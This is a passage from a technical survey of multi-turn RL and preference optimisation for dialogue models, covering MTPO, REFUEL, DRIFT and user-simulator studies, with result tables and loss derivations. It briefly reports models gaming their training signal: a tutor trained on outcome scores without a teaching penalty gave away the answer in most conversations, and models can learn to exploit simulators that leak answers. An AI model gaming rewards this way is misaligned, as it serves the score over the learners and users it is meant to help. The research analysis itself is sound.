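Shani's team used language models to simulate both the people and their preferences. They prompted Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, to write conversations in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution to a student with a preferred way of learning. Google Research's *Education Dialogue Dataset* contains 40,000 of these conversations for training and 7,234 for testing. The team trained one T5 model to play the teacher and another to play the student, in versions with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

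Gemini also supplied the preferences. Its instructions described a good interaction as one with clear, enthusiastic explanations and a student who feels free to ask questions and disagree. They explicitly excluded whether the student understood the topic. The experiment therefore measures how pleasant and engaging the lesson looks, and a teacher could win a comparison without teaching much.

For comparison, the team trained teachers on judgements of single replies, collected in two ways. In the first, Gemini read an unfinished conversation with two possible next replies and predicted which would lead to a better interaction. In the second, the conversation continued to the end from each reply, and Gemini compared the finished conversations. The single-turn RLHF teacher in the table was trained on the predictions.

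The table shows how often Gemini preferred each method to supervised fine-tuning and to single-turn RLHF, with 1,000 conversations per pairing.

| Method | Over supervised, 770M | Over supervised, 3B | Over single-turn RLHF, 770M | Over single-turn RLHF, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF | 79% | 71% | – | – |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 84% | 90% | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO, best variant | 91% | 96% | 72% | 93–95% |

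The last entry is a range because the paper gives two slightly inconsistent figures for that pairing. The best variant plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Shani and colleagues think it does better because the blend behaves less predictably, so the two conversations differ more and the verdict is more informative.

Multi-turn RLHF evaluates whole conversations, as MTPO does, but maximises the score from a fixed reward model instead of using self-play, so it helps separate the effects of these two features. For the smaller teacher, switching from single replies to whole conversations made little difference (a 55% win rate). Replacing the fixed score with self-play made a larger difference, with MTPO beating multi-turn RLHF 71% of the time. For the larger teacher, both changes had large effects.

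Flan-T5 XL, a much smaller judge, compared more of the methods, with three training runs of each. Against supervised fine-tuning, MTPO won 91% of the time, single-turn RLHF 84% and multi-turn RLHF 79%. Multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF in 60% of direct comparisons, but its lower win rate against supervised fine-tuning means that whole-conversation feedback was not better by every measure.

When Gemini judged replies after seeing the rest of the conversation, the resulting teacher beat the supervised model 80% of the time, which was no better than when Gemini had to predict the consequences. Shani and colleagues suggest that these judgements become outdated as the policy changes, because they reflect what followed a reply under the old policy. Aiming for a Nash equilibrium didn't help by itself either. With single-turn feedback, the Nash versions beat the supervised model only 65% to 68%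 of the time.

### How much of the margin comes from bad teachers

The prompt Gemini received for the demonstrations gave the teacher "a small chance" of succeeding. It also gave each teacher a preferred method and one of five reactions to students who wanted something else: getting frustrated, blaming the student, giving up, possibly insisting on the method, or possibly adapting to the student.

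If the team drew evenly from its lists, the teacher's method suited the student in only about 19% of the conversations, and in about 65% the method didn't suit the student and the teacher also reacted in one of the four unhelpful ways. In one sample conversation, the teacher calls class discussions "a waste of time" and blames the student for not understanding.

Most of the training examples were deliberately written not to meet the standard of good teaching that Gemini used to judge the supervised model. Even if the model had copied every turn without error, it would have taught badly most of the time and lost badly in the comparison. The large margin over supervised fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence for the argument about compounding errors.

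If the judge ranks conversations consistently, a model that reproduces only the best 17% of the demonstrations would beat a model that reproduces all of them about 91% of the time, because it would always beat the worst 83% and win half its comparisons with the rest. Reproducing only the best 8% would raise the win rate to 96%. Selecting better examples could therefore account for the entire margin alone, without any planning or recovery from mistakes.

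This doesn't prove that it did. A real judge is less consistent, and a small model trained on fewer examples would copy them less accurately. The missing control is a supervised model trained only on the conversations that Gemini rated highest. It would have been easy to build because the team already had a judge. The original prompt even included a request for Gemini to estimate the probability that the student had understood, though the released data omit this estimate.

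Copying mediocre tutors can also produce a large gap when the judgements concern single replies, as in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*.

In that 2025 paper, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to copy human tutors got an overall teaching score of 4.73, and a version trained with DPO on preferences between single replies scored 9.37.

MTPO and single-turn RLHF started from the same supervised model, so bad demonstrations can't explain MTPO's win over single-turn RLHF in the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence for judging whole conversations than for replacing supervised learning. The weak starting model may still have helped MTPO, because an AI judge can easily recognise a hostile teacher from a full transcript, and dropping the hostility is a large improvement that takes little planning.

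Shani and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. T5 was already old and small in 2024. The conversations last about ten turns, too few to test whether the advantage grows in longer conversations. Gemini wrote the demonstrations, supplied the training preferences and judged the main results. The team used Flan-T5 as a second judge because its verdicts correlated with Gemini's.

### Selling a car without seeing the price

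In the team's second experiment, a dealer tries to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible. A program can extract the price from the transcript, so the true goal is known and the experiment can measure how much worse a learner does when it sees only comparisons.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average of 58.4. MTPO reached 58.6 with a preference model trained in advance on comparisons, and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2 with a reward model trained on the same kind of data. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.3. MTPO reached only 57.1 when its comparisons came directly from the true prices. Exact comparisons should be at least as useful as a model's predictions of them, so differences of about a point may come from training details.

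The gap between MTPO and RLHF is more surprising, because the team used the Bradley–Terry formula to generate the preferences from prices. The preferences therefore came from a single hidden score, which the reward model could in principle have learned. Shani and colleagues suggest that preference models may generalise better because they depend less on the policy that produced the data. The results don't include a supervised dealer, so they don't show whether imitation would have done worse.

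Yu tested the same idea in six simulated environments, with at least ten training runs for each main claim. Learning from comparisons worked about as well as learning from numerical scores at the same points, though it did worse than a standard algorithm with full rewards on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. AI judges were also 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they compared two outcomes than when they scored each separately. But when Yu trained policies for a landing task using only an AI judge's comparisons, they landed much less often than policies trained on perfect comparisons. Nearly every attempt failed early in training, and the judge could hardly tell one failure from another. A dialogue model that starts out poor could have the same problem.

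### Larger models since 2024

Later work has used larger models but gives less support to whole-conversation comparisons than the original experiment did. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B and kept the Nash target but collected a preference at every turn. They also tested two baselines that used DPO on the best and worst of five samples. One compared complete conversations from the first message, and the other compared continuations from a given turn. GPT-4o mini rated the results from 1 to 10.

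| Training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, complete conversations | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| DPO, turn by turn | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| Nash target, turn by turn | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |

The untrained model scored 6.22, so three rounds of DPO on complete conversations made it worse. SPPO, which learns from win rates between complete conversations, reached 6.58. Wu and colleagues also tried using the rest of the conversation to estimate the value of each reply. This helped slightly in the first two rounds and made little difference by the third.

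These results don't directly contradict Shani's. GPT-4o mini rated each turn and the team averaged the ratings, which favours methods that improve single turns. A test in which an early reply had large delayed effects might have given different results.

*Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) also found only limited gains from learning at the level of whole conversations. Its own turn-by-turn method did best and needed 500 sampled conversations instead of 1,000. But the whole-conversation methods it tested were supervised fine-tuning and KTO, which learns from examples labelled good or bad, so it didn't test anything like MTPO.

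The closest newer counterpart to the teacher experiment uses scores instead of pairwise preferences. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. For each problem, the tutor held eight conversations of up to 16 turns. Each received one score at the end, based on how often the student could then solve the problem, minus a penalty if AI judges objected to the teaching. The update favoured conversations that scored above the average of the eight.

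| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| Multi-turn DPO on stored data | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| Whole-conversation score, no teaching penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Whole-conversation score, penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |

This is stronger evidence than the T5 experiment in some ways, because the model is larger and the score includes whether the student can solve the problem. The choice of score also matters a lot, since the tutor usually gave away the answer when trained without the teaching penalty. Supervised fine-tuning is again a weak baseline, because it left the model worse than before any tutoring training. The original model is a fairer comparison, and the tutor trained with the penalty beat it by 14 points while giving away far fewer answers.

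Developers of general-purpose models have adopted part of the approach. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) and *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) both describe reinforcement learning in which a model compares the policy's reply with a reference reply, using the full conversation so far as context. Both methods still judge one reply at a time. This stage raised the 3-billion-parameter Nanbeige model's score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 47.7 to 55.1.

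*SimAI* (2026) uses preferences between whole conversations to train a user simulator, a model that plays the human side. It uses about 6,900 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A second system scores each finished conversation by how well it reflects a target psychological profile, and DPO then trains the simulator to favour the conversations that match best.

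## Training on the model's own conversations

Unlike ordinary RLHF, MTPO trains the model on conversations it held itself and has the judge score whole conversations instead of single replies. Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL, their method that makes the same two changes, with versions that make only one. Each change seems to add two or three points to the win rate, although the test was too small to confirm gains of that size. Both changes need a simulated user, and newer experiments show that an unrealistic one can cancel the benefit or make the model worse.

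### Two endings from the same point

REFUEL, short for "regressing the relative future", begins each training example with an opening question from a dataset. It picks a conversation length H of one to five turns at random, and then a turn h within that length. The model talks to a simulated user for H turns. REFUEL then goes back to turn h, has the model write a second reply to the same history, and continues the conversation from there to turn H. A reward model gives each finished conversation one score, R for the first version and R′ for the second.

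The two conversations are identical up to turn h, so on average R − R′ measures the effect of choosing one reply over the other. The difference for any single pair is noisy, because the simulated user may answer differently each time. REFUEL saves memory by not using MTPO's value function, but it needs a language model as the user, because a person can't return to turn h and carry on as if the first version had never happened.

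The training loss comes from the same closed-form optimum as in RLHF, with two substitutions. The expected final score Q(s, y) takes the place of the reward for a single reply, and the previous policy πₜ takes the place of the supervised model as the reference. The best next policy is then

πₜ₊₁(y | s) = πₜ(y | s) · exp(η · Q(s, y)) / Z(s),

where η is the step size. Nobody can compute Z(s), because it is a sum over every possible reply. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

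Q(s, y) = (1/η) · [log(πₜ₊₁(y | s) / πₜ(y | s)) + log Z(s)].

As in DPO, subtracting the same equation for the second reply y′ removes Z(s), which depends only on the history:

Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′) = (1/η) · [log(πₜ₊₁(y | s) / πₜ(y | s)) − log(πₜ₊₁(y′ | s) / πₜ(y′ | s))].

REFUEL puts the measured difference R − R′ in place of the left-hand side and adjusts the new policy until the two sides agree as closely as possible:

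loss = { (1/η) · [log(πₜ₊₁(y | s) / πₜ(y | s)) − log(πₜ₊₁(y′ | s) / πₜ(y′ | s))] − (R − R′) }².

This is ordinary least-squares regression, which estimates the average of its targets, so with enough pairs the noise in individual conversations averages out.

REFUEL uses the size of each difference in score, while DPO uses only which ending scored higher. In the invented tutoring example, suppose the simulated student's difficulty becomes apparent only after the tutor replies, and asking to see some working scores 1 point lower than explaining brackets in 60% of the pairs and 6 points higher in 40%. DPO would favour the explanation. REFUEL fits the average difference, which is 1.8 points in favour of the question. With η = 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.9, or about 2.5. A tutor that asked 10% of the time would ask 21% of the time after one round and 40% after two. The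 share would keep rising in later rounds because REFUEL's basic update, unlike MTPO's, does not pull the policy back towards the original model.

Gao and colleagues also prove that REFUEL can do about as well as any policy that its training conversations cover. After enough rounds, the shortfall is at most about H · √(C · ε / 2), where H is the number of turns, ε is the average squared error of the regression, and C measures coverage. C is the product of two ratios, which are how much more often the better policy reaches some history than the policy in training does, and how much more often it gives some reply. C can grow exponentially with H. For example, if a better tutor is twice as likely to give the right reply at every turn, C reaches 2 to the power H. Its square root is about 6 for five turns and about 1,000 for twenty, so the guarantee means little for long conversations unless the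 better policy is very similar to the current one.

### Separating the two changes

The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on opening questions from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. The larger Llama 3.1 70B played the user in both training and testing. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test questions, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

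The team tried four restricted variants with three algorithms: DPO, RLOO (which favours replies that score above the model's other attempts) and REBEL (which applies REFUEL's squared loss to single replies). REFUEL is REBEL with both changes, so the REBEL column gives the most direct comparison. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over turns one to five.

| Histories | Replies | Reward counts | DPO | REBEL | RLOO |
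|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | Last reply | 45.8 | 46.7 | 46.4 |
| Recorded | Model's own | Last reply | 51.6 | 51.5 | 44.3 |
| Model's own | Model's own | Last reply | 53.7 | 54.2 | 48.0 |
| Recorded | Model's own | Rest of conversation | 52.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Model's own | Model's own | Rest of conversation | – | 56.3 (REFUEL) | – |

A second round of training raised REFUEL to 56.6%.

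With REBEL, training on the model's own conversation histories instead of recorded ones adds 2.7 points, and so does a reward that counts the rest of the conversation instead of only the last reply. Once either change is in place, adding the other gains a further 2.1 points, so the two look about equally useful and their effects roughly add up. Gao and colleagues put more emphasis on the model's own histories, and report that methods using them consistently beat methods that start from recorded ones. RLOO is an exception in their results. It scores 50.2% with recorded histories and a reward that counts the rest of the conversation, but 48.0% with its own histories and a reward for only the last reply.

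With 500 test conversations, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Averaging over the five turns makes the estimates somewhat more precise, but less than five separate tests would, because all the turns come from the same conversations. REFUEL's lead of about 10 points over the fully recorded variants is too large to be explained by sampling error. The gain of 5 to 6 points that DPO and REBEL got from training on the model's own last replies is probably real, though RLOO got slightly worse. None of the gaps of two or three points is large enough by itself to rule out chance. Both changes helped with all three algorithms, which is some evidence that the effects are real, but the algorithms shared one judge and one type of test question.

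The variants also differed in how many long conversations they trained on. The simulated conversations were spread evenly from one to five turns, so about 20% had five. Of the recorded histories used with the model's own replies, 54% had one turn and 3% had five. In the TurnWise experiments, just adding multi-turn transcripts to the training data improved a model's replies late in a conversation, so part of the benefit of self-generated histories may come from their length. Drawing the same mix of lengths from the recorded data would have settled this. Differences in length don't explain the benefit of long-term reward when the histories are the model's own, because REFUEL and the matching REBEL variant trained on the same mix.

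A second experiment replaced the simulated user with messages from a dataset, sent in a fixed order whatever the model replied. On UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model, while REBEL won 73.4% with self-generated histories and 70.4% with recorded ones. REFUEL's lead of 6.2 points over the better REBEL result is a little over two standard errors. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, the three results in the same order were 82.8%, 80.2% and 79.6%, too close to tell apart.

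Long-term reward on recorded histories gave very uneven results in this second experiment. With REBEL it reached 78.6% on the Anthropic data but only 34.4% on UltraInteract, far below the untrained model. With RLOO it reached only 33.3% on UltraInteract, so the problem was not specific to REBEL.

None of these comparisons includes a model with supervised training on the task. Every variant starts from a finished chat model and learns from reward scores. The experiments provide evidence about how to do reinforcement learning for conversations, but they do not test whether it beats a method that needs less compute, such as ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations that the reward model scored highest.

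### An 8B model against a 70B model

Gao and colleagues emphasise that in the later turns the REFUEL model overtook Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times its size. The comparison again uses win rates against the original 8B model.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
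| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| REBEL, recorded histories, last reply | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |

REFUEL's lead at turns four and five is 3 to 4 points, only about one standard error. The 70B model's 15-point lead at the first turn is statistically reliable, as is the loss of that lead by the fourth. Averaged over all five turns, the 70B model still led, 61.2% to REFUEL's 56.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, the next release of the small model, averaged 55.4% without this training.

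GPT-4 may be worse at telling longer conversations apart, which would push every win rate towards 50%. That could explain some of the 70B model's decline, but not the rise in REFUEL's win rate. Training on later turns is a likely reason for the rise. The REBEL variant in the last row did over half its training on first turns, and it did best there. REFUEL was also trained with the same simulated user as in the test, whereas nobody had tuned the 70B model to that user. The conversations stopped at five turns, so it is unknown whether REFUEL's advantage would keep growing.

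The REFUEL model also wrote shorter replies and repeated fewer calculations from earlier turns, which a reader of a long transcript would probably like. But its replies weren't necessarily more accurate. In the conversation the team chose to illustrate these differences, the model wrongly converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm.

### When the simulated user is wrong

A model that trains with a simulated user gets practice with its own mistakes, but the user may not react to them as a person would. Wang and colleagues, who proved the quadratic bound for dialogue policies, also proved one for simulators. It compares the conversations that a single fixed policy has with real and with simulated users. In place of εₕ it has δₕ, which measures in the same way how far the two kinds of user differ in the probabilities they give to each possible next message, averaged over histories from conversations with real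 users. With rewards between −R and R as before, their Theorem 3.2 is

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R · Σₕ (H − h + 1) · δₕ.

The proof is the earlier one with the roles reversed. The model's replies add nothing to the gap between the two sets of histories, and each user message adds at most δₕ.

Suppose real students object to a wrong explanation half the time, simulated students object 10% of the time, and they behave alike otherwise. After a wrong explanation, the probabilities of objecting and not objecting each differ by 0.4, so the differences sum to 0.8. If the tutor is wrong at 5% of turns, δₕ is 0.04. With R = 1, the real and simulated results can differ by up to 1.1 points over 7 turns and 8.4 points over 20.

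Like the bound for policies, this is only a maximum, and harmless differences in wording count towards it. The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. If simulated students let wrong explanations pass, training does less to discourage them, so the tutor may give more of them, which would raise δₕ.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in conversations of up to seven exchanges. In one task, the model worked through hard mathematics problems with a simulated student. In the other, it edited a document for a user whose first instructions were vague. The rewards were task scores rather than preferences. The mathematics reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The editing reward was BLEU, which measures how much the final document's wording overlaps with a reference version.

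The first simulator was Qwen2.5 7B, instructed to act as a user. The team then calibrated it by supervised fine-tuning on the user's side of multi-turn conversations. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs on 200 test items per task.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| DPO on stored conversations | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 |
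| Reinforcement learning, recorded histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, uncalibrated simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

The clearest result is that the uncalibrated simulator harmed editing, lowering the score from 33.8 to 26.1. Calibration raised the score to 34.6, which is about the same as the 33.8 from training on recorded histories, since the difference is within the spread between runs. In mathematics, the rise from 85.0% to 89.3% is hardly larger than the spread, and a test of 200 problems has a standard error of more than two points. The full rise from 85.0% to 91.5% is more likely to be real.

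Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop in editing, but they warn that prompted simulators, which can see the target answer, tend to reveal it and to accept wrong work, and that a model can learn to exploit this. In the editing task, the reward compared the final document with the reference, so accepting wrong work couldn't have raised it alone. Leaked answers could have. A model that learns to copy them does well in training but badly with a user who reveals less, so leaks are a possible cause of the drop. The model's average output also grew from 2,470 tokens to 4,000.

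They credit interactive training with teaching the model to recover from errors, but their breakdown of the mathematics results doesn't support this well. Of the 29 problems that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, they attribute 62% to solving the problem directly, 24% to reading its structure correctly and 14% to better use of algebra. In one case, the original model misread the nested root √(√(x² − 16) − 3) and repeated the mistake through 14 turns despite the user's corrections. The trained model read the expression correctly the first time, so this case doesn't show it recovering from an error.

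A larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the user's messages in the calibration data, according to Wang and colleagues' appendix, although they describe the data as real human interactions. The same model played the user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers, so calibration made the simulated user in training more like the one in the test. The results support the theorem's general point that the two should match, but they don't show that the trained model would do better with human users.

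### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same automated agent serving them. They scored how closely each model resembled people, from 0 to 100, based on how it behaved, how it rated the agent and how often the agent succeeded. The best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

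People were less tidy and less patient than the models simulating them. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers often opened with a name, an email address and an order number, while a person would just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators more often politely tried another approach. The simulators' habits make the agent's work easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

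This test included both models that Wang and colleagues used as simulators. Qwen3-235B, which supplied the calibration data, scored 71.1, barely above the 69.5 of the small model it was supposed to improve. On the part of the score that covers reactions to errors, it got only 56.3, against the small model's 74.8. Zhou and colleagues measured those reactions by matching words and phrases in customer-service chats, so the figures may not carry over to tutoring. Still, a model meant to learn to recover from its own mistakes needs a simulated user that reacts to them realistically.

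Task scores can also be a poor guide to what users think. Zhou and colleagues compared the benchmark's automatic check with people's own judgments. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may come from known faults in the benchmark.

Simulated users differ from real ones in similar ways in other settings. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message and real users averaged 12.8. Asking the simulator to be terse or showing it real messages changed such averages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones, scoring at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*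 (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some common human behaviours and added others that people didn't show. Combining two simulators with different gaps was a first step towards covering the full range of human behaviour.

If the problem is that the simulated user is a model trained to be a good assistant, another remedy is to train a model on what users write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model called UserLM. UserLM spread a request over several messages and ended conversations more realistically than an assistant model prompted to play the user. It also gave a more realistic estimate of how well GPT-4o handles conversations about mathematics and coding.

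However, UserLM scored only 62.0 in Zhou's comparison, below most of the prompted models. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such specialised models follow complex role-playing instructions poorly. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also describes fine-tuned simulators as often more realistic but harder to adapt to new kinds of user. Such simulators may work well for the kind of conversation they were trained on but badly for one with a detailed script.

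### Do people prefer the trained assistant?

A realistic simulator is useful for training only if it leads to a better assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by changing only the simulator. They trained assistants based on Qwen2.5 3B with reinforcement learning on conversations of up to five user messages. Two judge models scored each whole conversation against the user's goal, which the assistant could not see. One assistant's simulator was Qwen2.5 14B, prompted to play a user, and another's was the same model after fine-tuning on people's messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

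Afterwards, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two assistants, picking the better of two replies at each of at least five turns. They chose the assistant trained with the role-playing model over the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so that training made no detectable difference. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time (54.3 to 61.8), and over the role-play-trained one 57.3% of the time.

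Simulated tests alone would have hidden the failure of the role-playing simulator. The assistant trained with it improved from an average score of 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same simulator. The assistant's average score also rose from 61.1 to 73.0 with a second fine-tuned simulator that no assistant had trained with, though the assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator reached 82.8.

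Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing simulator. They used WildBench, a benchmark in which the assistant writes the last reply in a real conversation and AI judges check it against a list of requirements. Each percentage in the table is the share of comparisons in which the trained assistant beat the untrained one.

| Simulated user during training | Wins over untrained assistant |
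|---|---|
| Role-playing, 14B | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, with real opening messages | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, with varied personalities | 61.3% |
| The same, with a newer 32B model | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages, 14B | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages, 32B | 75.0% |

Real opening messages and personalities helped. Using a larger model brought a significant further gain for the fine-tuned simulator but not for the role-playing one. The advantage of fine-tuning was greatest in creative writing, role play and editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. This fits Wang's results, in which the uncalibrated simulator did harm in editing but not in mathematics. When a question has one correct answer, the assistant's success depends less on how the user behaves.

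Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, and its results weaken the case for self-generated conversations. It wrote single replies to recorded histories from WildChat, and the same judges scored each reply. On WildBench, this assistant beat the 14B role-play-trained assistants in 57% to 63% of comparisons and tied with the one trained on the fine-tuned 14B simulator, winning 49.3%. Recorded histories with real people's messages worked better for training than the model's own conversations with an unrealistic user.

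WildBench favors the assistant trained on recorded histories because the test has the same form as its training. In full conversations with five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. Training on recorded histories still scored higher than the best role-play training, 80.9 to 76.8, with the simulator that none of the assistants had trained with. The human study did not include the assistant trained on recorded histories, so we don't know whether people would prefer it to the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

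As a compromise, Suh and colleagues suggest starting training partway through a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns. This gives the simulator less time to drift from human behaviour. With the same δ at every turn, the bound in Theorem 3.2 is 6Rδ for three simulated turns and 15Rδ for five. But the earlier replies then come from another model, so some of the original distribution shift returns. Gao's variant with long-term reward on recorded histories had much the same design. It matched training on self-generated histories in the simulator experiment, but on UltraInteract's fixed questions it lost to the untrained model two times out of three.

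## Supervised training with self-generated or reward-weighted data

Suh's results suggest that the choice of training data can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Supporters of supervised fine-tuning can base their best reply on this. If the problem comes from training on a fixed set of other people's conversations, the developer can keep the supervised loss and have the model generate new conversations itself. The developer then trains the model on only the best of them, weights each one by its score, or has a teacher model grade the replies.

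### Copying the best conversations

Filtered imitation is rejection sampling applied to whole conversations instead of single replies. The model holds several conversations that start from the same opening message, and the developer trains it on its own replies in the best ones. The improved model can then generate the next batch of conversations.

The filter can keep a tutoring conversation in which the model expands a bracket wrongly, admits the mistake and leads the student to the right answer. The training data then includes examples of the model recovering from its own mistakes. But the model is also trained to reproduce the wrong expansion, unless the developer excludes that reply from the loss.

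Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, of all the distributions that always succeed, the one left after filtering out the failures has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Jiang and colleagues describe research showing that imitating selected examples maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement-learning objective. However, filtering discards information about how good or bad each conversation was, and someone has to choose the cut-off.

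### Turning rewards into weights

Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, avoid a cut-off by starting from the closed-form optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. For a whole conversation τ with score R(τ), it is

p*(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β) / Z,

where p₀ is the distribution of conversations that the reference model produces.

Reinforcement learning minimises KL(p ‖ p*), where p is the distribution of the current model's conversations. This is an average over p, so the developer needs new conversations after every update. DRIFT minimises KL(p* ‖ p) instead, which is an average over p*, and p* stays the same throughout training. Minimising it means making conversations from p* as likely as possible, which is supervised learning. Nobody can sample from p* directly, but conversations from p₀ will do if each one counts in proportion to p*/p₀:

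w(τ) = exp(R(τ)/β) / Z,

loss = −(average over sampled conversations of w(τ) · Σₕ log π(yₕ | sₕ)).

In practice, Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the conversations sampled from one opening, so their weights average 1.

Suppose a tutor has three conversations with the student who is stuck on 3(x − 2) = 12. In conversation A, the tutor never finds the bracket error and scores 0. In B, it first blames the division, then finds the error, and scores 0.5. In C, it asks for the student's working, finds the error at once, and scores 1. With β = 0.5, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Their average is 3.70, so the weights are 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00. The table shows each conversation's share of the total weight.

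| Conversation | Score | Ordinary imitation | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Best one only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 33% | 25% | 9% | 0.005% | 0% |
| B | 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 24% | 0.7% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 33% | 42% | 67% | 99.3% | 100% |

A large β gives something close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and a small β gives something close to filtered imitation.

Swapping the direction of the divergence doesn't change which model is best if the model can represent p* exactly, because both versions are then zero at p*. If it can't, the best model can differ between the two. Mu and colleagues prove that the difference is negligible when the model is already close to p*, but the model isn't close to p* when training starts.

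*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the score itself as the weight. The expected score of a new policy equals the average of R · u over the old policy's conversations, where R is a conversation's score and u is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, the average of R · (1 + log u) is a lower bound on the expected score, and maximising this bound is supervised learning with weight R. The bound is exact only when the two policies are the same, and it loosens as they diverge.

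This method, Refit, gives A, B and C shares of 0%, 33% and 67%. If the same conversations had scored 9, 9.5 and 10, the shares would be 32%, 33% and 35%, which is almost ordinary imitation. A second version, Swift, therefore subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives weights of −1, 0 and 1. The negative weight makes the replies in A less likely, which copying alone can't do.

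### Rare successes and lucky users

Reward weighting can only reinforce conversations that the model has produced. Suppose a tutoring session succeeds only if every reply is good, and each reply is good 80% of the time. About a third of five-turn sessions succeed, so 16 attempts will almost certainly include a success. Only 1.2% of twenty-turn sessions succeed, so 16 attempts will include no success 83% of the time.

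If all the conversations from one opening fail, DRIFT still gives them an average weight of 1, so the model learns to imitate failures. When Mu and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each problem, all 16 failed on 5.8% of problems and all 16 succeeded on 34.6%. With four attempts, the shares were 11.5% and 52.9%. Weighting has little effect when all attempts fail or all succeed, and they found that training with few attempts gave results close to unweighted imitation.

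The weights can also become too uneven. At β = 0.1, conversation C has 99.3% of the weight, so the model learns almost nothing from the other two. If a faulty judge gave C its high score, training mostly reinforces that error. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to estimate Z to a fixed accuracy grows exponentially as β shrinks. Mu and colleagues got their best results with a moderate β, which for their rewards was 0.1.

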